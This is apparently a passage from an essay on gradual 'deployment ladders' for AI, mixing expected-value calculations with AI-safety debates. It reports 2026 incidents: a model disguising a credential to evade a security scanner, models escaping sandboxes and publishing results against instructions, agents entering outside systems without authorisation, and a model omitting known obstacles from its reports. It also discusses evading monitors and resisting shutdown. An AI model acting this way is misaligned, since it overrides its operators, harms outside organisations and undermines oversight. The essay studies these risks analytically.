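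Now suppose the developer can first run a trial that costs 5 points and reveals 80% of serious faults. The developer abandons any assistant that turns out to be faulty and launches the rest. Out of 100 such assistants, 90 are sound and 10 are faulty. The trial exposes 8 of the faulty ones, and 2 still reach the city. The average value is now

0.9 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 5 = 65

Running trials is worth 75 points more, on average, than launching directly, even though the developer finds nothing in 92 of the 100 trials. Someone who looked at any one of those 92 might call it a waste of money, as critics said of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2.

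If the trial reveals no faults, the developer loses 5 points on the trial and then faces the same average loss from launching, for a total average of −15. If the trial reveals a share q of serious faults, then trying and launching is worth 100q − 15 on average. This beats launching directly when q is above 5%, but beats doing nothing only when q is above 15%. Between 5% and 15%, a trial makes the launch less bad but still not worthwhile. A developer who only compares launching with and without a trial would miss this.

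The calculation leaves out repairs, which are a large part of the case for iterative deployment. If the developer could reliably fix the 8 faulty assistants that the trial exposes and then launch them, the average would rise from 65 to 73. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A trial that wrongly rejected a tenth of the sound assistants would lower the average by 9 points.

The size of the possible loss has a much greater effect. The table keeps all the other figures the same.

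| Loss from launching a faulty assistant | Value of launching directly | Value with a trial that reveals 80% of faults | Share of faults the trial must reveal to beat doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 84 | Any |
| 200 | 70 | 81 | Any |
| 1,000 | −10 | 65 | More than 15% |
| 10,000 | −910 | −115 | More than 91.5% |
| 100,000 | −9,910 | −1,915 | More than 99.15% |

When the possible loss is small, the developer can launch and fix problems as they appear. When it exceeds 4,250 points, even the trial that reveals 80% of faults does not justify a launch. A trial that worked well at smaller steps may therefore be inadequate at larger ones, even if it is just as accurate. If phase changes happen as thezvi expects, it will also become less accurate. With a possible loss of 10,000 points and only half of faults revealed, running the trial and launching is worth −415 points.

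### When the trial does harm

So far the trial itself has done no lasting harm. But a faulty assistant can do damage during the trial, and stopping it afterwards only prevents the rest. Let s be the share of the harm that a faulty assistant does irreversibly during the trial. Trying and launching is then worth

100 × q × (1 − s) − 15

for the original loss of 1,000 points. The trial helps only to the extent that it reveals faults while most of the harm is still avoidable. With q at 80%, a trial in which 1% of the harm occurs is worth 64 points, and one in which half occurs is worth 25. If all the harm occurs during the trial, the value is −15 however good the detection is. The developer has learned about the fault, but the city has already paid for it.

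This gives a ladder's operators several things to check before they rely on a trial.

A trial can reveal a harm only if the harm appears while the trial is running. Some faults take longer to appear than the sycophancy in GPT-4o did. Suppose the signs of a bad maintenance plan take five years on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing each month until they do. A three-month trial would reveal about 5% of such faults, so it would be hardly better than launching directly. It would take about ten months to reveal 15% and eight years to reveal 80%.

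The harm also has to stay within the trial. Giving the budget assistant to only 1% of households limits the damage if each mistake affects one household. It does not help much if the assistant posts the city's payroll records online. That could happen while it is serving a single household, and other people can copy the records before anyone notices.

Finally, people must be able to reverse the consequences of a deployment, which is different from reversing the deployment itself. Operators can restore the previous day's version of an assistant in an hour and ask a bank to return a mistaken transfer, but if the assistant ended a family's lease and another family has moved in, they can't give the flat back. Restoring an earlier model also cannot undo decisions that people made on the withdrawn model's advice.

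A small deployment step doesn't guarantee any of this. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully mitigated it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". But several of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 began during research and internal testing, before any public release.

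### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

The most detailed example is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work unsupervised on a task for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of people internal access and monitored how the model behaved. The model did things that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

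In one case, the model was looking for private solutions that other systems had submitted to an evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a credential. The model then split and disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. It stated, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

A safeguard that approves actions one at a time can miss this, because each action may look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. The case also shows a limit to testing a preference model by its predictions. The model's output described the scanner as something to circumvent, so the failure was probably not a simple misunderstanding of the scanner's purpose.

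OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training them to remember better kept their behaviour in line with those instructions for longer. This is good evidence for deploying in gradually larger steps, since short tasks might never have exposed the problem, however many the model passed. OpenAI reports that doing better on tests it built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. It added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user.

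#### The result that OpenAI could not take back

Another incident in the same report supports the critics. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside systems, and published the result.

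OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite the submission. One of the six came from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which found the submission while the firm Prime Intellect was evaluating the model on the same contest, and then built on the method.

The direct harm was small, and the other participants probably benefited. The failure matters for the ladder because it spread beyond the test meant to examine the model, and closing the submission did not remove the information from other people's work. If the model had published private data or attack instructions, OpenAI could have reacted just as quickly and still been too late, so s is close to 1 for this kind of failure.

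The incident also weakens the argument from continuous progress. OpenAI says its earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox blocked them. Persistence may have increased gradually from one model to the next, but the consequences did not, because the result either stayed inside the company or became public.

#### How strong was the evidence for restoring access?

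To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out before running.

A replay is a reasonable check that a repair addresses a known fault, although the model may not misbehave the same way each time. It is a much weaker check for faults nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Since the model's tasks could last days or weeks, that record may include few of the longest ones. The record supports continuing limited access under close monitoring, but would be weak support for a much larger deployment.

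OpenAI similarly concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or go back. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which has an interest in showing that its policy works. But it includes failures that outsiders might not otherwise have known about, and evidence that some had lasting effects.

### Pauses, a shelved release and a new one

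During an evaluation in the same month as the July report, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This applies the same gradual steps to training, with a small run serving as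 the trial for a large one. eWeek puts the additional computing needed for monitoring during development at 20%.

OpenAI tested and strengthened its research environments during the August pause, but in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

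*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

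These events are evidence that OpenAI will interrupt training when it finds a serious fault, but also that testing can harm people outside the company, who never agreed to take part. In the worked example, the trial lost 5 points and did no lasting damage. A similar calculation for these models would need to include the harm to the organisations whose systems the agents entered. Each incident helped OpenAI find weaknesses, but the September escape suggests that fixing the weaknesses found in one incident was not enough to prevent the next.

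#### A gate that held

In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced publicly available model. The title of Ray's (2026) article quotes the company's explanation: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) presents the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures catch up.

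OpenAI's decision to scrap a release is better evidence for a deployment ladder than another successful launch would have been, because a gate that has never stopped a release may not be able to stop one. The reasons were also close to the problems that a ladder for a preference model is meant to catch. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and with how it told users about the work it had done.

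OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. On most alignment tests, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last public version, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI was comparing it with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so it may still communicate better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI gave no numerical threshold when it explained why it shelved GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell from that explanation how much had to improve.

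The system card also reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both could lower the share of faults that a trial reveals. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first externally released OpenAI model to meet OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Trials are least useful when possible damage rises and detection falls, though these test results do not show how far detection has fallen in practice.

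#### Where the first rung begins

If research models can do harm outside the company, the gradual steps have to start before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has since 2025 required safeguards during development for models that reach its highest capability level, Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. An internal group of experts recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide whether to continue therefore belong to the organisation that would bear the losses from a delay.

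On 18 November, the day after GPT-6.2's release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, discusses what tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can reveal and where each falls short.

Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now think a few of their newest models may never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees describe unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. The options under discussion include keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Neither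 company had announced a general halt when that report appeared.

Keeping a model inside the laboratory reduces the number of people who can misuse it or depend on it. Anthropic told Axios that this does not eliminate the risks, and the escapes during testing support this. Keeping the model inside also changes the feedback its developers get. Engineers can test whether it respects the limits of a sandbox, but they can't tell the developers how a family in debt would want it to manage their money.

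## The last step, which no rung tests

Developers can study a model inside the laboratory for years, but if they want it to run a city, they eventually have to let it run one. Some of what it does there may be beyond correction. The case for taking that step usually goes like this:

1. The system passed at rungs 1 to n.
2. If a system passes at rungs 1 to n, it will also serve people well at rung n+1.
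3. So it will serve people well at rung n+1.

Tests can establish the first line. The second is a linking premise, an assumption that success under one set of conditions carries over to another. The system confirmed one instance of this premise when it passed rung 1 and then did well at rung 2. By rung n, the operators have confirmed n − 1 instances, but they have not confirmed the step from n to n+1.

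One reply is that every rung was once untested. If being untested were a reason not to take the last step, it would also have been a reason not to take the first, and by the same reasoning nobody could open a new bridge. This reply is correct up to a point. Any prediction about new conditions needs a premise linking them to the conditions already tested, so needing one is not a defect specific to deployment ladders.

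If the premise is false on rung 2 and the budget assistant misjudges families in debt, the families complain and the operators retrain the model. The operators need the premise to be true only at a decisive step, where people can't correct the result afterwards.

A completed ladder can also make the premise look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at a new rung, and the operators allow up to three attempts. The system then has a 99.9% chance of passing any one rung and a 98% chance of passing all 20. The report to the city council lists 20 passes. But a decisive step allows only one attempt, so the system's chance of success is 90% even if that step is no harder than the others.

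Operators should therefore count first attempts, of which about two in 20 would have failed here. A perfect record of 20 first attempts would be better evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance that a run of successes continues, would then give 21/22, or about 95%. However, the formula treats the decisive step as one more draw from the same pool, and people disagree about whether it is.

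### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the problem its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He is writing about AI systems that are far more capable than a budget assistant and could kill everyone if they had the wrong goals. He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, and that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. But he argues that they have to get the "first critical try" right, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

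His standard is not perfection. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalising it afterwards. They have to train it where failure is harmless and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations. Yudkowsky expects this to fail partly because some problems will first appear at dangerous levels of ability, and others will return after an early fix seemed to remove them. One such problem is a system that deceives its developers by deliberately behaving well. If this problem falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear, about half of them will first arise after it does. That figure is only illustrative, because it rests on his guess about the order.

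Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only to the extent that they foresee all the problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise.

He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Adler's review, they call the central difficulty a gap between "before" and "after". Before, the AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers have to do their safety work in the first period, and that work has to remain effective in the second.

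*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticises an analogy from the book, in which people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, nobody can see where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. The post objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a world. But that experience would look the same whether or not the top rung explodes, because every rung below it is safe and rewarding. The post also criticises the book for describing accidents in reactors and spacecraft while ignoring the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. It grants that this choice makes sense if there is a single threshold beyond which no recovery is possible, but a record of safe rungs can't settle whether such a threshold exists.

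### Options that no safe trial contains

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI in it could choose to disempower humanity and would have a real chance of succeeding. All other situations are safe inputs. Developers can train and test an AI on as many safe inputs as they like, but by definition none of them gives it that choice, which is the one that matters most.

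The same thing can happen on a smaller scale in the city. Suppose two candidate preference models remain after rung 3, one that scores budgets by residents' welfare and another that scores them by officials' approval.

| What the assistant can do | Residents' welfare | Officials' approval | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bridges | 10 | 8 | Always |
| Postpone repairs and report it honestly | −20 | 2 | Always |
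| Postpone repairs and edit the inspection reports | −20 | 9 | Once the assistant controls the reports |

As long as an independent engineer writes the reports, both models recommend repairing the bridges, and officials could compare their recommendations for decades without finding a difference. When the city lets the assistant commission the inspections, the third option becomes available and the models' recommendations differ.

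Testers can and should stage this option by giving the assistant control of some fake reports. Staging gets harder as the stakes rise. In Yudkowsky's account, a system first considers overpowering its operators for real when it expects to succeed. A staged version tests that choice only if the system believes the situation is real. Otherwise, the testers learn how it behaves when it thinks they are watching. Yudkowsky also expects training against the staged version to produce patches that would fail in a much more capable system.

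Some evidence can't be faked for a test. Carlsmith gives the example of the factors of a number that would take an enormous amount of computing power to factor. Testers can't show a system the factors without finding them first, so they can't test how it would act if it saw them.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the difficulty to that of King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters when he had only seen how they behaved while he was king. *Generalization and caution agenda* describes leaving human supervision as itself a critical distribution shift. Operators can rehearse some of this shift by loosening supervision a little on each rung, but not the change from supervision that could still stop the system to supervision that couldn't.

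People might get a warning before the last step. A comment on *A non-review* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger rivals later. People would learn a lot from a failed attempt. But the comment points out that a system that could succeed with 95% confidence would still face a new situation, and systems that had waited would not have given themselves away.

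Carlsmith would rather developers increase an AI's capabilities while its options are still limited, study the new system thoroughly, and only then extend its options. On a ladder, this means never upgrading the model and widening its permissions on the same rung. The operators then know the system well when it gets a new option, even though the option is new to them both.

### Why abilities might carry over when goals don't

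A system could become more competent in unfamiliar conditions while its good behaviour breaks down. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives given in plain English and answer moral questions correctly. They let designated characters remove them from a game, and they refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training, in what Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The system keeps its skill at avoiding wishful thinking but loses its willingness to be shut down.

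His explanation is that accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so systems trained in many different ways learn the same lessons about it. Nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers intended. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions.

If the budget assistant overestimates tax revenue, the error will show up in the city's accounts within a year, whether or not anyone at city hall is paying attention. But the accounts will never show that it values officials' approval instead of residents' welfare. Only a person can notice that and object. As the assistant improves, its errors about revenue will tend to disappear even without feedback from people, while its errors about what to value can remain.

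The main evidence for the sharp left turn is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, and for a long time their appetites helped them do that. Humans then became capable enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy the same appetites without having children. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, finds the analogy weak because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it might break down only at abilities far beyond today's.

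The breeding programme is a good analogy for a ladder whose operators retrain at each rung. It also has a last generation that the breeders can check, and Christiano expects it to break down eventually, somewhere after that generation. He and Soares disagree about how far the safe range extends.

Soares anticipates the complaint that his view is unfalsifiable. He says that success at answering moral questions was never evidence against it. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance. He admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. But if passing tests isn't evidence against a sharp left turn, it isn't evidence for one either, so most of the support for his view has to come from a single historical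 case.

Some people think the opposite, that alignment carries over further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both cases and comes out mostly pessimistic. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision an AI has. If it is right about those assumptions, evidence from closely supervised rungs will apply mainly to closely supervised systems.

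### When trial and error stops working

The last step can go wrong without a sudden jump in capability. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes ordinary engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He lists a sudden jump and deliberate deception as familiar ways the loop can fail, but concentrates on less dramatic ones.

Problems can become hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same structure, since it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. Some problems get fixed, and those that remain are harder to see. This can happen even if the AI isn't very capable, because people already systematically overlook some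 kinds of mistakes.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans, but never thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people took decades of large-scale use to appear, and a laboratory test of an engine could not have revealed them.

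An AI adviser could suggest better questions, but people would have to know whether to trust it. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from a dung heap. If one AI told the lord the powder will explode and another told him the heap is for seeing distant places, he couldn't tell which was right, even if the two debated, because he lacks the background.

The last failure, which Wentworth takes from an earlier post by Christiano, concerns what people measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether that vote would lead to the society he wants, because nobody can observe the right answer and compare. In most fields, engineers know what they want and the difficulty is getting it. A preference model is an attempt to find out what people want, so the loop has no independent measure of success.

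Wentworth reasons that if trial and error works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the worlds in which it fails. This is sound advice about where to spend effort if one accepts the premise, but it is not evidence that trial and error will fail. He acknowledges that large organisations constantly hide problems and that civilisation has survived. He answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology, but that concerns the size of the stakes and is little guide to how often trial and error fails.

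### What people can learn beforehand

Christiano agrees that developers need to succeed at the first critical try, and that trial and error may not force them to solve the problem in time. He objects when Yudkowsky goes from there to claiming that developers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. They can build small-scale examples of the failures they fear, set standards for understanding a system's internal workings, and work on theoretical questions that can be answered without a dangerous system.

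He also expects a gradual approach to the critical try, as OpenAI does in its argument for iterative deployment. Before an AI can do something that would let it overpower humanity, other AIs will have done slightly less impressive things. Developers constantly train for impressive results, so training should weed out systems that conceal their abilities. They can also keep training as capability grows, so good behaviour doesn't have to transfer from a weak system to a vastly stronger one in one step.

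Christiano also answers Yudkowsky's "half of the problems" by arguing that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, the problems it hides make no difference, because the deception alone is fatal. If they solve it, they can see the remaining problems and study those. This works for problems that deception conceals, but not for those that arise only when a system has real power, because even an honest system may not know how it would behave with options it has never had.

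The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The company saw its models evade a scanner and leave a sandbox while people could still pause them, which is the kind of small, informative failure Christiano expects. But another escape followed a round of repairs, and Yudkowsky had warned that problems might return after a first patch.

Developers may not learn about alignment even when they can. Christiano thinks they can probably build valuable products without solving it, so they can push ahead while the important questions remain open. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has less effect on the scientific one. The operators of a ladder face the same temptation, because they can choose tests that the system will pass and never run the experiment that might have exposed an error.

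#### Iterating towards a correctable system

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether careful people could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it until it fully does. This property, called corrigibility, means letting people change the system or shut it down. The essay's example, Yunna, is an AI that works like a team of a thousand very clever people. She reasons in readable language. Specialists examine her internal workings, and others set traps to see whether she misbehaves when she thinks nobody is watching. One wise and cautious person gives her instructions.

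These are generous assumptions, and the essay still expects the attempt to fail. It disputes only that failure is certain. It gives a sudden jump in capability a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception and hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility is 70%. Treating the dangers as independent gives

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

as the chance of success. Independence matters a lot here. If the dangers tend to strike in the same worlds, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. If they tend to strike in different ones, it could be zero. The essay offers the numbers as thinking aloud, and they can't bear much more weight than that.

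Wentworth replies in the comments that training selects what Yunna writes and doesn't directly influence how she thinks. She can learn to produce text that sounds like an honest search of her own mind for bad intentions, and faking the search may be easier than doing it. The essayist answers him with the example of a student of algebra. Each correct answer could come from cheating or a shallow trick, but if the student keeps passing harder tests with the teacher out of the room, it becomes reasonable to say that the student understands algebra.

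Wentworth thinks this method rarely works in practice, because people are usually wrong about how their observations relate to what they care about. Fields that make progress despite such problems often have customers who can recognise a bad product. A preference model has such customers on the lower rungs, where families can read their own bank statements, but loses them as the deployments get larger.

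### Four ways to close or avoid the gap

People sometimes succeed at something important on the first try. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if handed a gun, though Bob has never had the chance. Much of this confidence comes from general knowledge about people and the fact that Bob would go to prison, rather than from Bob's record. The first crewed moon landing also succeeded, after many tests of the parts, but it was not decisive in the sense used here because the programme could have continued after a crash. Adler notes that a failed superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no one to carry on.

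So for the last rung, operators need to support the linking premise with something other than more passes, or find a way to do without it.

#### Understanding the mechanism

If operators knew how the preference model computes its scores, they could predict what it would do with options it has never had. In the bridge example, they might find that changing the model's estimate of residents' welfare changes a budget's score, while changing its forecast of officials' approval does not. That would tell the two candidates apart without offering either of them control of the inspection reports.

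Carlsmith describes several ways to get such knowledge. Developers can build systems that reason in readable text, or study the network's internals directly. They can already do a little of this. In one demonstration, researchers found the part of a Claude model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it until the model connected every topic to the bridge. Carlsmith also wants a much more intensive science of AI behaviour. Researchers would run automated tests across a huge range of situations after each change in training, and use the results to build theories that predict how behaviour generalises. He thinks this might justify as much trust in an AI as people can have in a human, though he wouldn't give any human the option of disempowering everyone else.

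The model may not have to resemble a human mind. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This makes the linking premise easier to satisfy, because it has to hold only for situations the system will actually meet.

The method requires a great deal of research, which must be repeated after every retraining because a retrained model may work differently. Yudkowsky warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Suppose 20 of 100 trained models are bad and a detector catches 18 of them. If the developers discard those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 are bad, or 2.4%. If they instead train the 18 until the detector no longer flags them, and half have only learned to evade it, 11 of the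 100 are bad and the detector catches none of them. Operators should therefore keep some detectors out of training and use them only to decide whether to deploy a model.

Yudkowsky adds that people could discover bad intentions in a system and still not know how to build one without them. Christiano considers him unreasonably pessimistic about this research and largely ignorant of its current state, but agrees that the problem looks hard.

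#### Proving a bound on change

A mathematical limit on how much worse things can get between rung n and rung n+1 would establish the linking premise by itself. It would be especially useful for long periods of operation, where a clean record adds little and confidence depends almost entirely on prior belief.

A decisive step removes the chance to correct mistakes, so the possible loss jumps even if everything else changes smoothly. Suppose a bad maintenance plan costs a city 1 point a month. If officials notice after six months and cancel it, the city loses 6 points. If the same plan comes with a contract that nobody can cancel for 50 years, the city loses 600. The plan and the residents' preferences are the same in both cases, but the second loss is a hundred times larger. A slope limit high enough to cover this jump would permit almost no movement on the lower rungs.

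Operators can make part of the last step gradual by lengthening commitments, say from six months to one year and then to two. They would then see how the harm from errors grows with the time it takes to reverse them. But they would still have to extrapolate from two years to 50. And a method that takes only provably safe steps, such as SafeOpt, can't reach good plans that are separated from its starting point by a harmful region.

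Proofs work better for narrow claims, such as the claim that a payment system can't release money without two signatures. A proof about a whole city's welfare would need a formal description of what the residents want, which the preference model is supposed to provide. Soares calls attempts to get provable safety guarantees for AGI "silly". The most pessimistic people in this debate ask for much less than proof and still don't expect to get it.

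#### Optimising less

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people probably couldn't build a reward function that they would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. An operator can accept this and limit how hard the AI optimises.

Quantilisation limits how often the assistant picks a ruinous plan, wherever the preference model is wrong. Suppose the officials would draft a ruinous plan once in 10,000 tries. The assistant drafts plans as the officials would, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top 1%. Even if the model's errors put every ruinous plan in the top 1%, they make up at most 1 in 100 of the plans there. The limit rises to 1 in 10 if the assistant picks from the top 0.1%, and there is no such limit if it always takes the highest-scoring plan.

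The drawback is that the assistant will rarely find plans the officials would almost never have thought of, and finding such plans may be why the city wanted it. The risk also accumulates. At a risk of 1 in 100 per decision, the chance of at least one ruinous plan in 100 decisions is up to 63%. The bound also depends on how often the officials' own plans are ruinous. They know this only for the powers they have had so far, and a decisive step changes those powers.

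Christiano is more hopeful about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the system they train. A ladder with retraining is meant to provide such a reward function. The operators can check at each rung that the reward model has kept up, but they have to assume it for the last step.

#### Keeping every step correctable

If no step is decisive, the harm stays bearable even if the operators remain wrong about the linking premise. The city could insist on two-year contracts, keep borrowing low, have an independent engineer write the inspection reports, and employ people who can draw up a budget unaided. Such arrangements cost money. Suppose a ten-year contract saves the city €100 million, but being locked into a bad one costs it €1 billion more than leaving early. Keeping the right to leave is then worth giving up the €100 million if there is more than a 10% chance that the contract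 is bad.

The system must also accept correction, which Yudkowsky thinks conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. A robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it. Yudkowsky compares training a capable system to be corrigible with teaching it arithmetic plus the exception that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold in training and fail on new problems.

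Christiano doesn't regard MIRI's failure as much evidence, since very few people have worked on the question. The hope in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* is that corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values. That would help a ladder, because a preference model with many errors would be tolerable if the system let people fix them. The linking premise would then have to cover only corrigibility. But the operators would still be assuming that a system that accepts correction when it has no choice will also accept it when it could refuse, and a trial in which it refused would not be safe. They can avoid this assumption only for as long as they can deny the system the power to refuse.

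They may not hold if competitors do without them. Yudkowsky argues that one careful developer can't solve the problem by sticking to weak systems, because someone else will build a strong one within a few years. He concludes that the first careful developer must use a powerful AI for a drastic act that prevents this, which would be about as decisive as a step can be. Christiano disagrees that any single act is needed. He thinks well-behaved AIs could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise use to grow.

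People can also lose the ability to correct the system without anyone deciding to give it up. In the post that Wentworth quotes, Christiano describes a world in which people slowly lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the city, an accountant retires and nobody replaces her because the assistant does her job. The city could reverse that decision in the days that follow, but ten years later nobody on the staff has ever written a budget.

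The city can test for this loss, though it can't test how an AI would behave when it could refuse correction. Every year, it can switch the assistant off for a month and have its own people do the work. If they can't, officials will know they were closer to a decisive step than the contracts suggested, and they can start hiring.
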